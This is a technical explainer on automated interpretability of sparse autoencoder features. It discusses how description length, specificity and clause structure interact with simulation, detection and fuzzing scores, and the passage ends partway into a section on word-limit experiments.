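# How the length and detail of feature descriptions affect automated interpretability scores

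## How feature descriptions are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what makes the internal units of another neural network activate. One model reads texts on which a unit activates and writes a short description of what those texts have in common. A second model uses that description to predict where the unit will activate in other texts, and the description is scored by how accurate those predictions are. Researchers use these scores to compare descriptions, the models that write them, and the methods that identify the units.

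Feature descriptions vary a lot in length. Among those that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined in *automating interpretability with agents*, one is two words and a quoted phrase, while another is 89 words of weekday markers and time ranges. The longer kind may predict better because it holds more information, but that depends on what the second model has to predict and how its answers are scored.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

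A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list, and it activates when its number is above zero. Early work tried to describe neurons one at a time, but a single neuron often activates on inputs with no visible connection to each other, a property called polysemanticity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons.

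A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to undo this packing. Its encoder turns the model's activations at a token into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few non-zero entries. In the SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 60 entries are non-zero at a time. Each entry in the list is a feature, or "latent", and features tend to be easier to describe than neurons. The same description methods work on both, so "feature" can mean any unit whose activation someone wants to describe, usually an SAE latent but a single neuron in older work.

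This tidier list is also long. Paulo and colleagues worked with SAEs of 16,000 to 262,000 features, with each SAE covering one location in one model. Using an SAE with 131,000 features at each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, would give about 5.5 million features. Describing them at a minute each would take one person roughly 46 years of full-time work. Machine-written descriptions are much cheaper, and Paulo and colleagues put their cost at $200 per million features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) mentions larger SAEs, with 1, 4 and 34 million features, for which even automated evaluation of every feature is infeasible.

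### The three steps

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI presented the work as a replacement for inspection by hand, which does not scale to networks with billions of parameters. Later pipelines keep the same three steps, and the figures below come from the version by Paulo and colleagues.

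1. **Collect activating texts.** The researchers run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature activates. Many features are rare. With the 131,000-feature SAEs, on average 15% of the features in a layer never activated at all on this sample.
2. **Write the description.** A language model, the explainer, sees 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Markers surround the activating tokens, and the strength of each activation follows the excerpt. The explainer's instructions, whose wording has effects of its own, ask for a concise description of the common pattern. Papers also call the result an explanation, an interpretation or a label.
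3. **Test the description.** Another language model, the scorer, receives the description and a fresh set of texts, and predicts where the feature activates. The test set has 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strength, and 100 non-activating ones. Non-activating texts that come from the corpus at random are called random negatives.

The description depends on which excerpts the explainer sees in the second step. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 texts and used the 20 with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues instead draw excerpts from the full range of activation strengths, because descriptions based only on the strongest examples were narrower and missed many weaker activations.

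Most current work runs these steps with Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper. Parkhamchuk and Payne call it the current standard for labelling SAE features. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions, runs a variant of Delphi's predecessor, and the benchmark SAEBench uses a detection test much like Delphi's. The library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, describes a sampler that splits each feature's texts into one set for the explainer and another for the scorer. However, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a recent version of Delphi draws both sets with the same random seed, so 10 of each feature's 50 test examples had already gone to the explainer. This overlap would tend to raise the scores of descriptions that fit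 their source examples too closely.

### Simulation

In simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts a number for every token of every test text: how strongly the feature should activate there if the description is right. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. With *a* for the real activation at a token, *p* for the predicted one, and bars for averages over all tokens of all test texts together, the formula is

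r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the feature's activation, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score. If a feature's activation is always either 0 or 3, a scorer that predicts 10 for every 3 and 0 for every 0 still gets a score of 1.

Most features are inactive on most texts, so a random sample would contain too few activations to measure anything. Bills and colleagues therefore also report scores on a mixture of the most strongly activating texts and random ones, and this "top-and-random" mixture became the usual choice. They also had a stricter test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. That test took too much compute for general use, so they based most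 of their results on the correlation, which turned out to be a reasonable substitute. Only just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a description that scored 0.8 or more.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so the main thing to predict is whether it activates, rather than how strongly. They therefore proposed two tests that take less compute.

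Detection works on whole texts. The scorer reads the description and five shuffled texts, and answers 1 or 0 for each: does this text activate the feature? Two rates summarise the answers. Sensitivity is the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of non-activating texts that it rejects. The detection score is their average, known as balanced accuracy:

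detection score = ½ × (sensitivity + true-negative rate)

This score equals the share of correct answers when there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. Some researchers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen activating text above a randomly chosen non-activating one.

Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens rather than whole texts. Some tokens in each test text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. A text is correctly marked if the feature activates on the marked tokens and wrongly marked if it does not. The fuzzing score is again balanced accuracy, this time over correctly and wrongly marked texts. Implementations differ in where they place the wrong marks. EleutherAI's first version of the test, from July 2024, put them on non-activating tokens inside activating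 texts, whereas the items that Chen analyses have them in texts where the feature never activates.

Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation. For 100,000 features with 100 test texts each, Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs $588 and fuzzing costs $676 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Simulation costs $3,600 in its cheapest form and $18,700 if the scorer has to write out a prediction token by token.

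### A worked example

EleutherAI illustrates the scoring problem with a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer that missed the preceding word might write the description "the word 'stop'". Here are four invented test texts, with the scorer's answers for detection and simulation.

| Test text | Real activation | Detection answer | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|---|
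| Please don't stop now | 8 on "stop" | yes | 10 on "stop" |
| It won't stop raining | 6 on "stop" | yes | 10 on "stop" |
| The bus stop moved | none | yes | 10 on "stop" |
| She bought green apples | none | no | none |

The scorer accepts both activating texts, so sensitivity is 1. It rejects only one of the two non-activating texts, so the true-negative rate is 0.5. The detection score is 0.75. Precision, the share of accepted texts on which the feature activates, is 2/3.

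Counting every word as one token gives 16 tokens for simulation. The numerator of the formula is 113.75 and the denominator is √(87.75 × 243.75) = 146.25, so the simulation score is 0.78, which is high for a description that leaves out half of the pattern. EleutherAI criticizes simulation more generally for the same problem, arguing that a scorer can mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation, which biases simulation towards broad descriptions.

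A description that is too narrow lowers the scores about as much here. If the description were "'stop' after 'don't'", the scorer would miss the second text and correctly reject the third. Sensitivity would be 0.5 and the true-negative rate 1, which gives the same detection score of 0.75. The simulation score would be 0.79. A single score doesn't show whether a description is too broad or too narrow, so sensitivity and the true-negative rate are also useful.

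Fuzzing might not detect that the description is too broad. If the wrong marks fall on "moved" in the third text and "green" in the fourth, the scorer judges all four texts correctly and the description gets a perfect score of 1. The score drops only if the random mark in the third text lands on "stop".

### Chance levels

Chance is 0.5 for detection and fuzzing, as it is for AUC, and 0 for simulation. A scorer that answers "yes" to everything gets 0.5 on detection or fuzzing because its sensitivity is 1 and its true-negative rate is 0. A scorer that guesses at random also gets about 0.5 because both rates are about one half. Paulo and colleagues checked these values by giving the scorer random descriptions, and the median scores were 0.51 for detection, 0.51 for fuzzing and −0.02 for simulation. With real descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, the medians were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.29. A score of 0.3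 is therefore typical for simulation but well below chance for detection.

The figure of 0.5 holds only if nothing except the description helps the scorer, and Chen shows that this can fail. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing texts for GPT-2 small are 17-token windows, and in most activating ones the feature peaks on the middle token. Over 500 random features, a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scores 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the actual scoring. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, and with wrong marks in random positions the rule's score drops to 0.880. Simulation has a similar weakness. On a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, GPT-4's predictions average 0.160, while a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts in each neuron's list, which are the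 most strongly activating, scores 0.227.

None of this proves that scorers exploit such cues, and Chen found no sign that they do in the few items where the middle-token cue and the right answer disagree. Still, a high score alone is weak evidence that a description is good. A better baseline is the score that the same scorer gets on the same texts when each description is swapped for one that belongs to another feature. On texts that Chen built to remove the position cue, one commercial scorer averaged 0.331 in simulation with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Comparing a short and a long description of the same feature on the same texts avoids part of the problem, since any cue in the texts is available with both.

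### Agreement between the scores and with people

Paulo and colleagues computed the scores for the same 800 descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the descriptions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Fuzzing agrees well with simulation (0.75) and detection (0.73), but detection and simulation agree much less with each other (0.44).

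The pattern makes sense because simulation and fuzzing test nearly the same skill. Activations are so sparse that simulation mostly requires finding the few tokens where the feature is active, while detection only requires recognizing the right kind of text. Extra words that help a scorer find the token could therefore raise fuzzing and simulation scores without changing detection scores, and extra words about the topic could do the reverse. Any claim that detailed descriptions "score higher" needs to specify the test. Some of the disagreement between tests probably comes from weak scorers. On a smaller set of 100 features, the correlation between detection and simulation scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the simulating instead of Llama.

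Earlier results were less consistent. In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, but detection and fuzzing scores did not correlate with each other on descriptions the explainer wrote from randomly sampled texts. The scorer was also very poor at recognising wrongly marked texts, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for it.

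Bills and colleagues found that human judges prefer descriptions with higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues asked raters to judge on a four-point scale how well a description fitted a text, for 81 features and 700 texts in all. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the ratings (Spearman correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared human and model judgments without using descriptions. They looked at five texts at a time and tried to spot the one on which the feature did not activate. Over 56 features they were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and their accuracy on each feature correlated 0.84 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task. The sample is small, and the judges were the researchers. Agreement is also easier to reach when people and models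 do the same task, whereas the raters in the earlier study did a different task from the models.

Fuzzing looks worse when judged by whether its scores are repeatable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the pipeline on features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and treated values under 0.5 as poor. When a different explainer of similar strength wrote the descriptions, stability was good for detection (0.75 and 0.85 on the two models), middling for simulation (0.57 and 0.44) and poor for fuzzing (0.30 and 0.13). When the explainer stayed the same but was given a new random draw of activating texts, stability was poor for all three methods, with simulation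 slightly below zero.

Scores averaged over many features vary much less than scores for single features. Across four very different text collections, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. If a longer description beats a shorter one by a few hundredths on a single feature, the difference could easily come from which example texts were drawn. Detecting a real effect of length or detail therefore requires many features or repeated draws.

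## Length, specificity and number of clauses

One description can be more detailed than another because it is longer, is more specific, or has more clauses. Length is the number of words. A description is more specific if it fits fewer texts. Clauses are the separate conditions and alternatives that a reader has to check, such as "only in recipes" or "or words for cushions". These properties often change together, but they don't have to, as four invented descriptions show.

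| Description | Words | Clauses | Texts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nouns | 1 | 1 condition | nearly all |
| "stop" after "don't" | 3 | 2 conditions | very few |
| rain, hail, sleet, snow or fog | 6 | 5 alternatives | some |
| words and phrases that occur in a variety of contexts, often conveying information about actions, events or ideas | 18 | 3 alternatives, all optional | nearly all |

The longest description here is about as vague as the shortest, partly because of the word "often". A condition that holds often but not always doesn't rule out any text.

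Real descriptions can be long without being more specific. The page for *eleuther_fuzz*, Neuronpedia's fuzzing score, includes a 76-word paragraph about the word "trend" and its compounds. Most of it lists kinds of documents and subjects in which the word appears, and it's hard to think of a text containing "trend" that the list would exclude. Specific descriptions can also be shorter. The narrow descriptions that Paulo and colleagues got from only the strongest activations were often more concise.

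### What added words do

Suppose an explainer starts with the description "words for rain" and adds something to it.

| Longer description | What the addition does | Texts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| words for rain in weather forecasts | narrows | fewer |
| words for rain, but not in song titles | excludes | fewer |
| words for rain or snow | widens | more |
| words for rain, such as "drizzle" | gives an example | the same |
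| words for rain, meaning terms that refer to rainfall | repeats | the same |

An exclusion is also a narrowing clause, because it reduces the number of texts that match the description. Examples are harder to classify, because they shouldn't change what the description means but might change how a scorer applies it. They might help the scorer recognise "drizzle" or lead it to reject "downpour". Comma-separated lists are also ambiguous, since their items could be examples of one concept or several unrelated alternatives. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating SAE feature descriptions, uses a judging prompt under which a list is acceptable only if its items describe one unified property. The prompt also calls for caution about broad lists and vague words such as "things" and "terms".

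The number of clauses in a description depends partly on vocabulary. "Rain, hail, sleet or snow" has four alternatives and "precipitation" has one, but both fit nearly the same texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) avoids this issue by treating any description, even "water OR river", as a single concept.

Adding ten clauses to a description could make it much narrower, much wider, or neither, because the type of clause matters more than the count. The proofs in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) use the facts that the overlap of two sets can't be larger than either set and that their union can't be smaller than either. A condition joined with "and" can therefore only reduce the number of texts that fit or leave it unchanged, while an alternative joined with "or" can only increase it or leave it unchanged.

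In an early example from image models, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) built descriptions by joining labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and searched for the formula that best matched the image regions where each neuron activated. Their score was the area shared by the formula and the neuron, divided by the total area that either covered. The mean score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron's single-concept label, "bullring", scored 0.05. The ten-concept version scored 0.17 and was mostly broader, covering sports fields in general, with eight alternatives (pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and so on) and two exclusions, one of them for football fields.

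These conditions favoured long descriptions, because a computer applied each formula exactly, using human annotations, and the search kept whichever additions raised the score. When an explainer model adds a clause, the clause is not guaranteed to raise the score, and a scorer model has to interpret it because it is written in ordinary language.

### When a clause raises the score

Paulo and colleagues point out that current scoring methods ignore length. Extra words can raise or lower a score only by changing which texts the scorer accepts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the strings the description refers to. The claim is wrong if the neuron stays inactive on a string that fits the description or activates on one that doesn't.

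Both errors are common even among descriptions with high scores. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64, so the descriptions were too broad, and average recall (sensitivity) was 0.50, so they were also too narrow. Both narrowing and widening clauses could have improved them.

The detection score is a balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the true-negative rate. A narrowing clause makes the scorer reject more texts of both kinds. It raises accuracy only if the true-negative rate goes up by more than sensitivity goes down. Suppose a broad description has a sensitivity of 0.95 and accepts 1% of non-activating texts. A narrowing clause reduces these figures to 0.90 and 0.1%. Accuracy then changes as follows:

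- Broad: ½ × (0.95 + 0.99) = 0.97
- Narrow: ½ × (0.90 + 0.999) = 0.95

The narrowing clause removes nine-tenths of the false positives but still lowers the score. Only 1% of non-activating texts were accepted without it, so removing every false positive would raise accuracy by at most 0.005. A clause that did this would lose the whole gain if it also excluded 1% of the activating texts.

Precision changes in the opposite direction. Consider a million ordinary texts and a feature that activates in 1,000 of them (0.1%). The broad description matches 950 of these but also 9,990 of the other 999,000, so its precision is about 9%. The narrow one matches 900 of the activating texts and 999 of the others, so its precision is about 47%. Someone using the description to find texts that activate the feature would probably prefer the narrow version, even though it has the lower detection score.

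The choice of test texts has a similar effect on correlation, the measure behind simulation. If both the predictions and the activations are simply yes or no for each text, the figures for this example are:

| Measure | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each kind | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Correlation, equal numbers of each kind | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Precision, ordinary text | 9% | 47% |
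| Correlation, ordinary text | 0.29 | 0.65 |

The broad description has a higher correlation than the narrow one on the balanced test set, but a lower correlation on ordinary text. Simulation usually uses a mixture of top-activating and random examples, which is closer to the balanced set.

The gap between accuracy and precision depends on how rare the feature is. With the same broad description, precision would be about 49% for a feature active in 1% of texts and about 1% for one active in 0.01%, while accuracy would stay at 0.97. This fits the warning in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) that overly broad descriptions become a more severe problem as SAEs grow and their features get sparser and more specific. Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to measure precision with GPT-4 simulations, so they used a less expensive method that describes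 a feature as a set of short word patterns. One of their examples had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so descriptions can also be too narrow.

A clause that widens a description has the opposite trade-off. It raises accuracy only if sensitivity rises by more than the true-negative rate falls. Suppose a feature activates on words for rain and snow, and the description "words for rain" has a sensitivity of 0.60 and matches 0.1% of non-activating texts. Adding "or other weather" makes the description match the snow texts, but also texts about wind and sunshine, which raises sensitivity to 0.90 and the share of non-activating texts matched to 2%. Accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.94, but if the feature is active in 0.1% of texts, precision falls from 38% to 4%.

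Adding a very loose clause to a description can therefore raise balanced accuracy. A clause that matches another 5% of activating texts raises the score as long as it wrongly matches less than 5% of the non-activating ones. For this feature, 5% of the non-activating texts is about 50 times the number of activating texts.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested this bias on many units in vision and language models. For each unit, they either removed a random half of the correct positive labels, to imitate a description that is too specific, or added random positive labels to double their number, to imitate one that is too generic. A reliable measure should fall by at least 0.001 in both cases. Balanced accuracy fell for 99% of units when the labels were too specific but for only 54% when they were too generic. Correlation fell for more than 99% of units in both cases when inputs were sampled uniformly,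 but for only 60% in the too-generic case when the sample was a mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

The asymmetry comes from averaging the two rates. For a perfectly described feature that is active in 0.1% of texts, losing half of the positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25, while doubling them lowers it by only 0.0005. Random labels are a crude substitute for broad descriptions, but the researchers got essentially identical results with real broader categories.

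### Random and close negatives

All of this depends on which non-activating texts are in the test. Random negatives can come from anywhere in the corpus, whereas researchers choose close negatives because they resemble the activating texts. In the earlier "stop" example, the text about apples is like a random negative and the one about a bus stop like a close negative.

In a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron activates on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "dog" misses the cat, so its sensitivity is 0.67, but it has no false positives and its balanced accuracy is 0.83. "Animal" also fits the close negatives (the bear, monkey and flamingo), so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. If those three images had shown cars instead, "animal" would have scored 1, the same as the correct description "pet".

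Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, and Paulo and colleagues note that a random text is unlikely to contain the token on which a given feature activates. A test that uses random texts as negatives therefore can't show whether the feature responds to the token everywhere or only in a particular context. Many of the clauses that narrow a description specify such a context.

Huang and colleagues make a similar point with a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the strings that fit the description are "2001", its precision is 0.5. OpenAI's simulation test used ten texts, of which five were random. If 0.1% of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the faulty description will almost always get a perfect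 score. Even with 100 random texts, the chance of catching the error is only about 10%.

Small tests also can't measure low error rates. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of crosscoders (relatives of the SAE), reports mean sensitivity and true-negative rates of at least 88%, based on ten strongly activating and 15 randomly selected examples per feature. One wrong answer among 15 negatives is a 7% error rate, so a test of this size can't distinguish a description that matches 1% of random texts from one that matches 0.1%.

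One of the two common ways to find close negatives is to look for texts with similar meanings. According to Delphi's documentation, the library uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the non-activating texts nearest to the activating ones. The documentation calls these texts "hard negatives". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also selects "close negative" sentences by similarity.

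The other way uses the SAE itself. Each feature has a decoder direction, the list of numbers it contributes when the decoder rebuilds the model's activations. Features with similar directions often respond to related things, so a text that activates a neighbouring feature but not the one being tested makes a useful close negative. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but left the results in an appendix because its method didn't fully account for features that activate together. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to 50 random negatives and up to 50 texts that activate another feature with a similar decoder direction.

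Changing the test texts to include close negatives can reverse the earlier result, even with the same descriptions. If the sensitivities stay at 0.95 and 0.90, but the broad description accepts 40% of close negatives and the narrow one accepts 5%, accuracy becomes 0.78 for the broad description and 0.93 for the narrow one.

When a user selects the similarity search, Delphi automatically switches to an explainer prompt that also includes non-activating examples. The descriptions scored in a run with close negatives may therefore differ from those scored in a run with random ones. To isolate the effect of the test texts, researchers have to save one set of descriptions and score it with both kinds of negatives.

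### Why more detail should raise scores

The case for more detail goes back to the beginning of automated interpretability. Bills and colleagues focused on short descriptions but acknowledged that some neurons' behavior may be impossible to describe succinctly. If a short description leaves out part of a neuron's behavior, a longer one should allow better predictions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, give some of the strongest evidence for this view. They trained a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. They then had Llama 3 8B predict every feature's activation from its description and the preceding text, and put the predictions back into Pythia. Pythia did about as badly as when they replaced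 the layer's output with zeros.

Paulo and Belrose attribute this mainly to false positives. Even if the scorer correctly rejected 99% of inactive features, it would still predict over 320 active features at a token, ten times the real number. It actually rejected about 80%, which gives roughly 6,500 false positives per token. They conclude that descriptions need more detail, and suggest finding that detail by comparing very similar features.

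The arithmetic is convincing, but they didn't test more detailed descriptions. Some of the false positives may also have come from the scorer, because Llama predicted high activations far more often than they really occurred. A better description might not have fixed that. The general argument that more detail raises scores needs three premises:

1. The detail is true of the feature.
2. The scorer can apply the detail.
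3. The test texts include cases where the detail matters.

If all three hold, the added detail should correct some of the scorer's mistakes without causing many new ones. Each can fail separately.

**The detail may be false.** A narrowing clause is true only if nearly all activating texts meet the condition. "In recipes" might seem like a good summary if it describes 90% of a feature's activating texts, but a scorer that applied it strictly would miss the other 10%, lowering sensitivity by 0.10. An explainer that sees 40 excerpts can easily mistake a coincidence for a rule. When EleutherAI gave its explainer extra information or asked it to reason step by step, scores didn't improve significantly, and the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions.

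An odd-looking exclusion can also be true. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead, an effect known as feature absorption. In that case, "mathematics, but not algebra" would be more accurate than "mathematics". Some evidence suggests that high-scoring descriptions can miss conditions like this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 that didn't activate on any of the new passages generated to activate them. Three of the eight may have stayed inactive because the passages began immediately with the relevant text, so the result isn't clear proof that the descriptions were missing a clause.

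A scorer may be unable to apply a detail added to a description. Ordinary language is often ambiguous. Huang and colleagues discuss the description "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. The range makes the description more specific, but two scorers could apply it differently. They also found that GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on descriptions involving spelling, because it reads tokens rather than letters. Other details need information that the test doesn't provide. A scorer given only 32 tokens can't always tell whether they come from "an article about tax law", so it has to guess or ignore the condition.

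**The test may not include the relevant cases.** A narrowing clause can improve the score only if the test includes non-activating texts that fit the rest of the description. For example, "but not in titles" can't help if no test text has the right word in a title. A widening clause can improve the score only if the test includes activating texts that the original description missed. If those texts are all weak activations, a test that uses only the strongest examples will leave them out. Even when a test samples the full range, the possible gain depends on how common the missed texts are. If they make up 1% of a feature's activating texts, a test with 100 activating texts will contain about one of them, and a widening clause that covers them perfectly will raise accuracy by about 0.005.

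## Word limits and wording in explainer prompts

Most pipelines require short descriptions from the explainer, and several forbid lists of examples, which would be an easy way to add detail. If more detail raises scores, these instructions could be lowering every feature's score. One recent experiment changed the word limit, and a few others changed the rest of the prompt.

### What the prompts ask for

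OpenAI's original explainer prompt asks the model to summarize "in a single sentence" what the neuron responds to, and not to list examples of words. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reprints the prompt in full. After some solved examples, with explanations such as "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about "the main thing the neuron does" for the explainer to complete. That ending might discourage extra clauses more than the length limit does, because a single sentence can still list many alternatives, while "the main thing" implies only one.

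OpenAI's default prompts are still available through Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which runs OpenAI's method on newer models. Two recent descriptions on its page are 8 and 12 words long.

Delphi's prompt, which Paulo and colleagues print in an appendix, sets no word or sentence count. It requires descriptions to be "short and concise", forbids lists of possible interpretations, and instructs the explainer to summarize patterns rather than give examples of important tokens. But it also opens with a request for an interpretation that "thoroughly encapsulates" the patterns in the text, and it gives no guidance on how to balance thoroughness with brevity.

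Paulo and colleagues believe shorter descriptions are generally more useful, and they plan to take length into account in future metrics. They don't base this preference on the scores. It makes sense for anyone who has to read thousands of descriptions, but descriptions of the most readable length may not predict activations best.

A third prompt, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, sets an explicit word range. It is meant to produce short descriptions from capable models with few instructions. In one stored output, the explainer (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) repeats its instructions before attempting an answer. According to these, the description should be specific and 3 to 20 words long, and it should not list tokens or use stock phrases such as "words related to", which add length but no information.

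Instructions to the scorer can also affect how much detail improves a description's score. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once rather than writing them one after another. Its scorer receives a one-sentence description and an instruction not to interpret it too specifically. A scorer that follows this instruction will probably give less weight to clauses that narrow the description, so adding them might not lead it to reject more texts.

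### Whether explainers follow the instructions

Explainer models don't always write short descriptions when asked to. Paulo and colleagues print eight Delphi descriptions of features that were active on a single sentence, and they picked the features at random rather than by score. The descriptions range from 9 to 29 words and average 19. Six contain the word "often", usually before an optional clause.

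The two shortest of the eight descriptions have some of the best scores. "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue" scores 0.90 on detection and 0.82 on fuzzing, and a nine-word description of feminine pronouns and nouns scores 0.95 and 0.88. The other six average 0.75 and 0.67. The longest begins with "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" and continues for another 16 words. It scores 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, which is not far above chance.

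Eight descriptions are too few to establish a trend, and even a strong trend wouldn't show that extra words lower scores. When a feature's pattern is unclear, the explainer may write more because it lists several possibilities and hedges each one. Longer descriptions could therefore score lower because they tend to be of features that are harder to describe. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers need to compare short and long descriptions of the same features.

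Neuronpedia's short prompt has the opposite result. Of 20 recent descriptions on its page, nine have one or two words, ten have three to five, and one is several hundred words of reasoning that repeats the explainer's instructions and breaks off before reaching an answer. Those instructions also allow a single word, so some of the shortest descriptions may follow them. Three of the 20 are just lists of words or word parts, which the instructions warn against.

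Apart from that one failure, none of the descriptions comes close to the 20-word maximum. Raising the maximum to 40 words would probably change very little. A limit affects length only if the explainer would otherwise exceed it, so an experiment on word limits has to measure how long the descriptions are.

### Other changes to the prompt

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) kept OpenAI's method but changed how the prompt presents the evidence. The original format puts each token on its own line next to its activation, which is hard to read and takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. The most successful alternative shows the text as normal, followed by a list of the tokens with the strongest activations. It reduced the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

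With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the new format raised the mean simulation score from 0.172 to 0.212. With GPT-4, the mean was about 0.174 with both formats. Five of the researchers also rated the descriptions on a five-point scale, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Their average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 for GPT-3.5 and stayed at 4.4 for GPT-4.

More information in the prompt didn't always help. A version that also highlighted the strongly activating tokens and gave their activation values scored 0.197 with GPT-3.5, better than the original but worse than the simpler format. Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers perform poorly when the prompt is too complex.

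These experiments don't test description length, because the new formats changed what the explainer read rather than how much it was asked to write. A much clearer prompt raised the simulation score by 0.04 for a weak explainer and had no measurable effect for a stronger one. Today's explainers are stronger still, so prompt layout probably matters even less now.

Paulo and colleagues also had the explainer reason step by step before writing its description (chain of thought), a change that could affect detail more directly. The explainer first lists a few of the marked words, then looks for features that the texts share, and finally forms a hypothesis. In the prompt's worked example, the marked words are idioms such as "over the moon". The sample reasoning first identifies them as "common idioms", then includes a check for anything missed and adds that the texts all convey positive sentiment.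 This addition narrows the final description to "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

An explainer that copied this habit would add more conditions to its descriptions. The scores hardly changed, though:

| Prompt | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with activation strengths | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Without activation strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 |

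Paulo and colleagues say in their appendix that step-by-step reasoning slightly raises scores, but these medians don't show an increase. They left it out of their main experiments because it took much more compute. The result is only indirect evidence about detail, because the reasoning might not have made the final descriptions longer or more specific. The test also used random negatives, so adding a clause that correctly narrows a description would rarely raise its score.

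Other work has found larger prompt effects. According to van der Ben and colleagues' review of earlier studies, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) showed that prompt construction and the use of solved examples both affect results. They also credit *FADE* with showing that scoring procedures can reward misleading descriptions. If so, a prompt can raise scores without making the descriptions more accurate.

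### A limit of ten words

The most direct test of length is in an appendix to the stability study by van der Ben and colleagues. They used a 16,384-feature SAE from the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) for Pythia-160M and trained their own 65,536-feature SAE for Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model.

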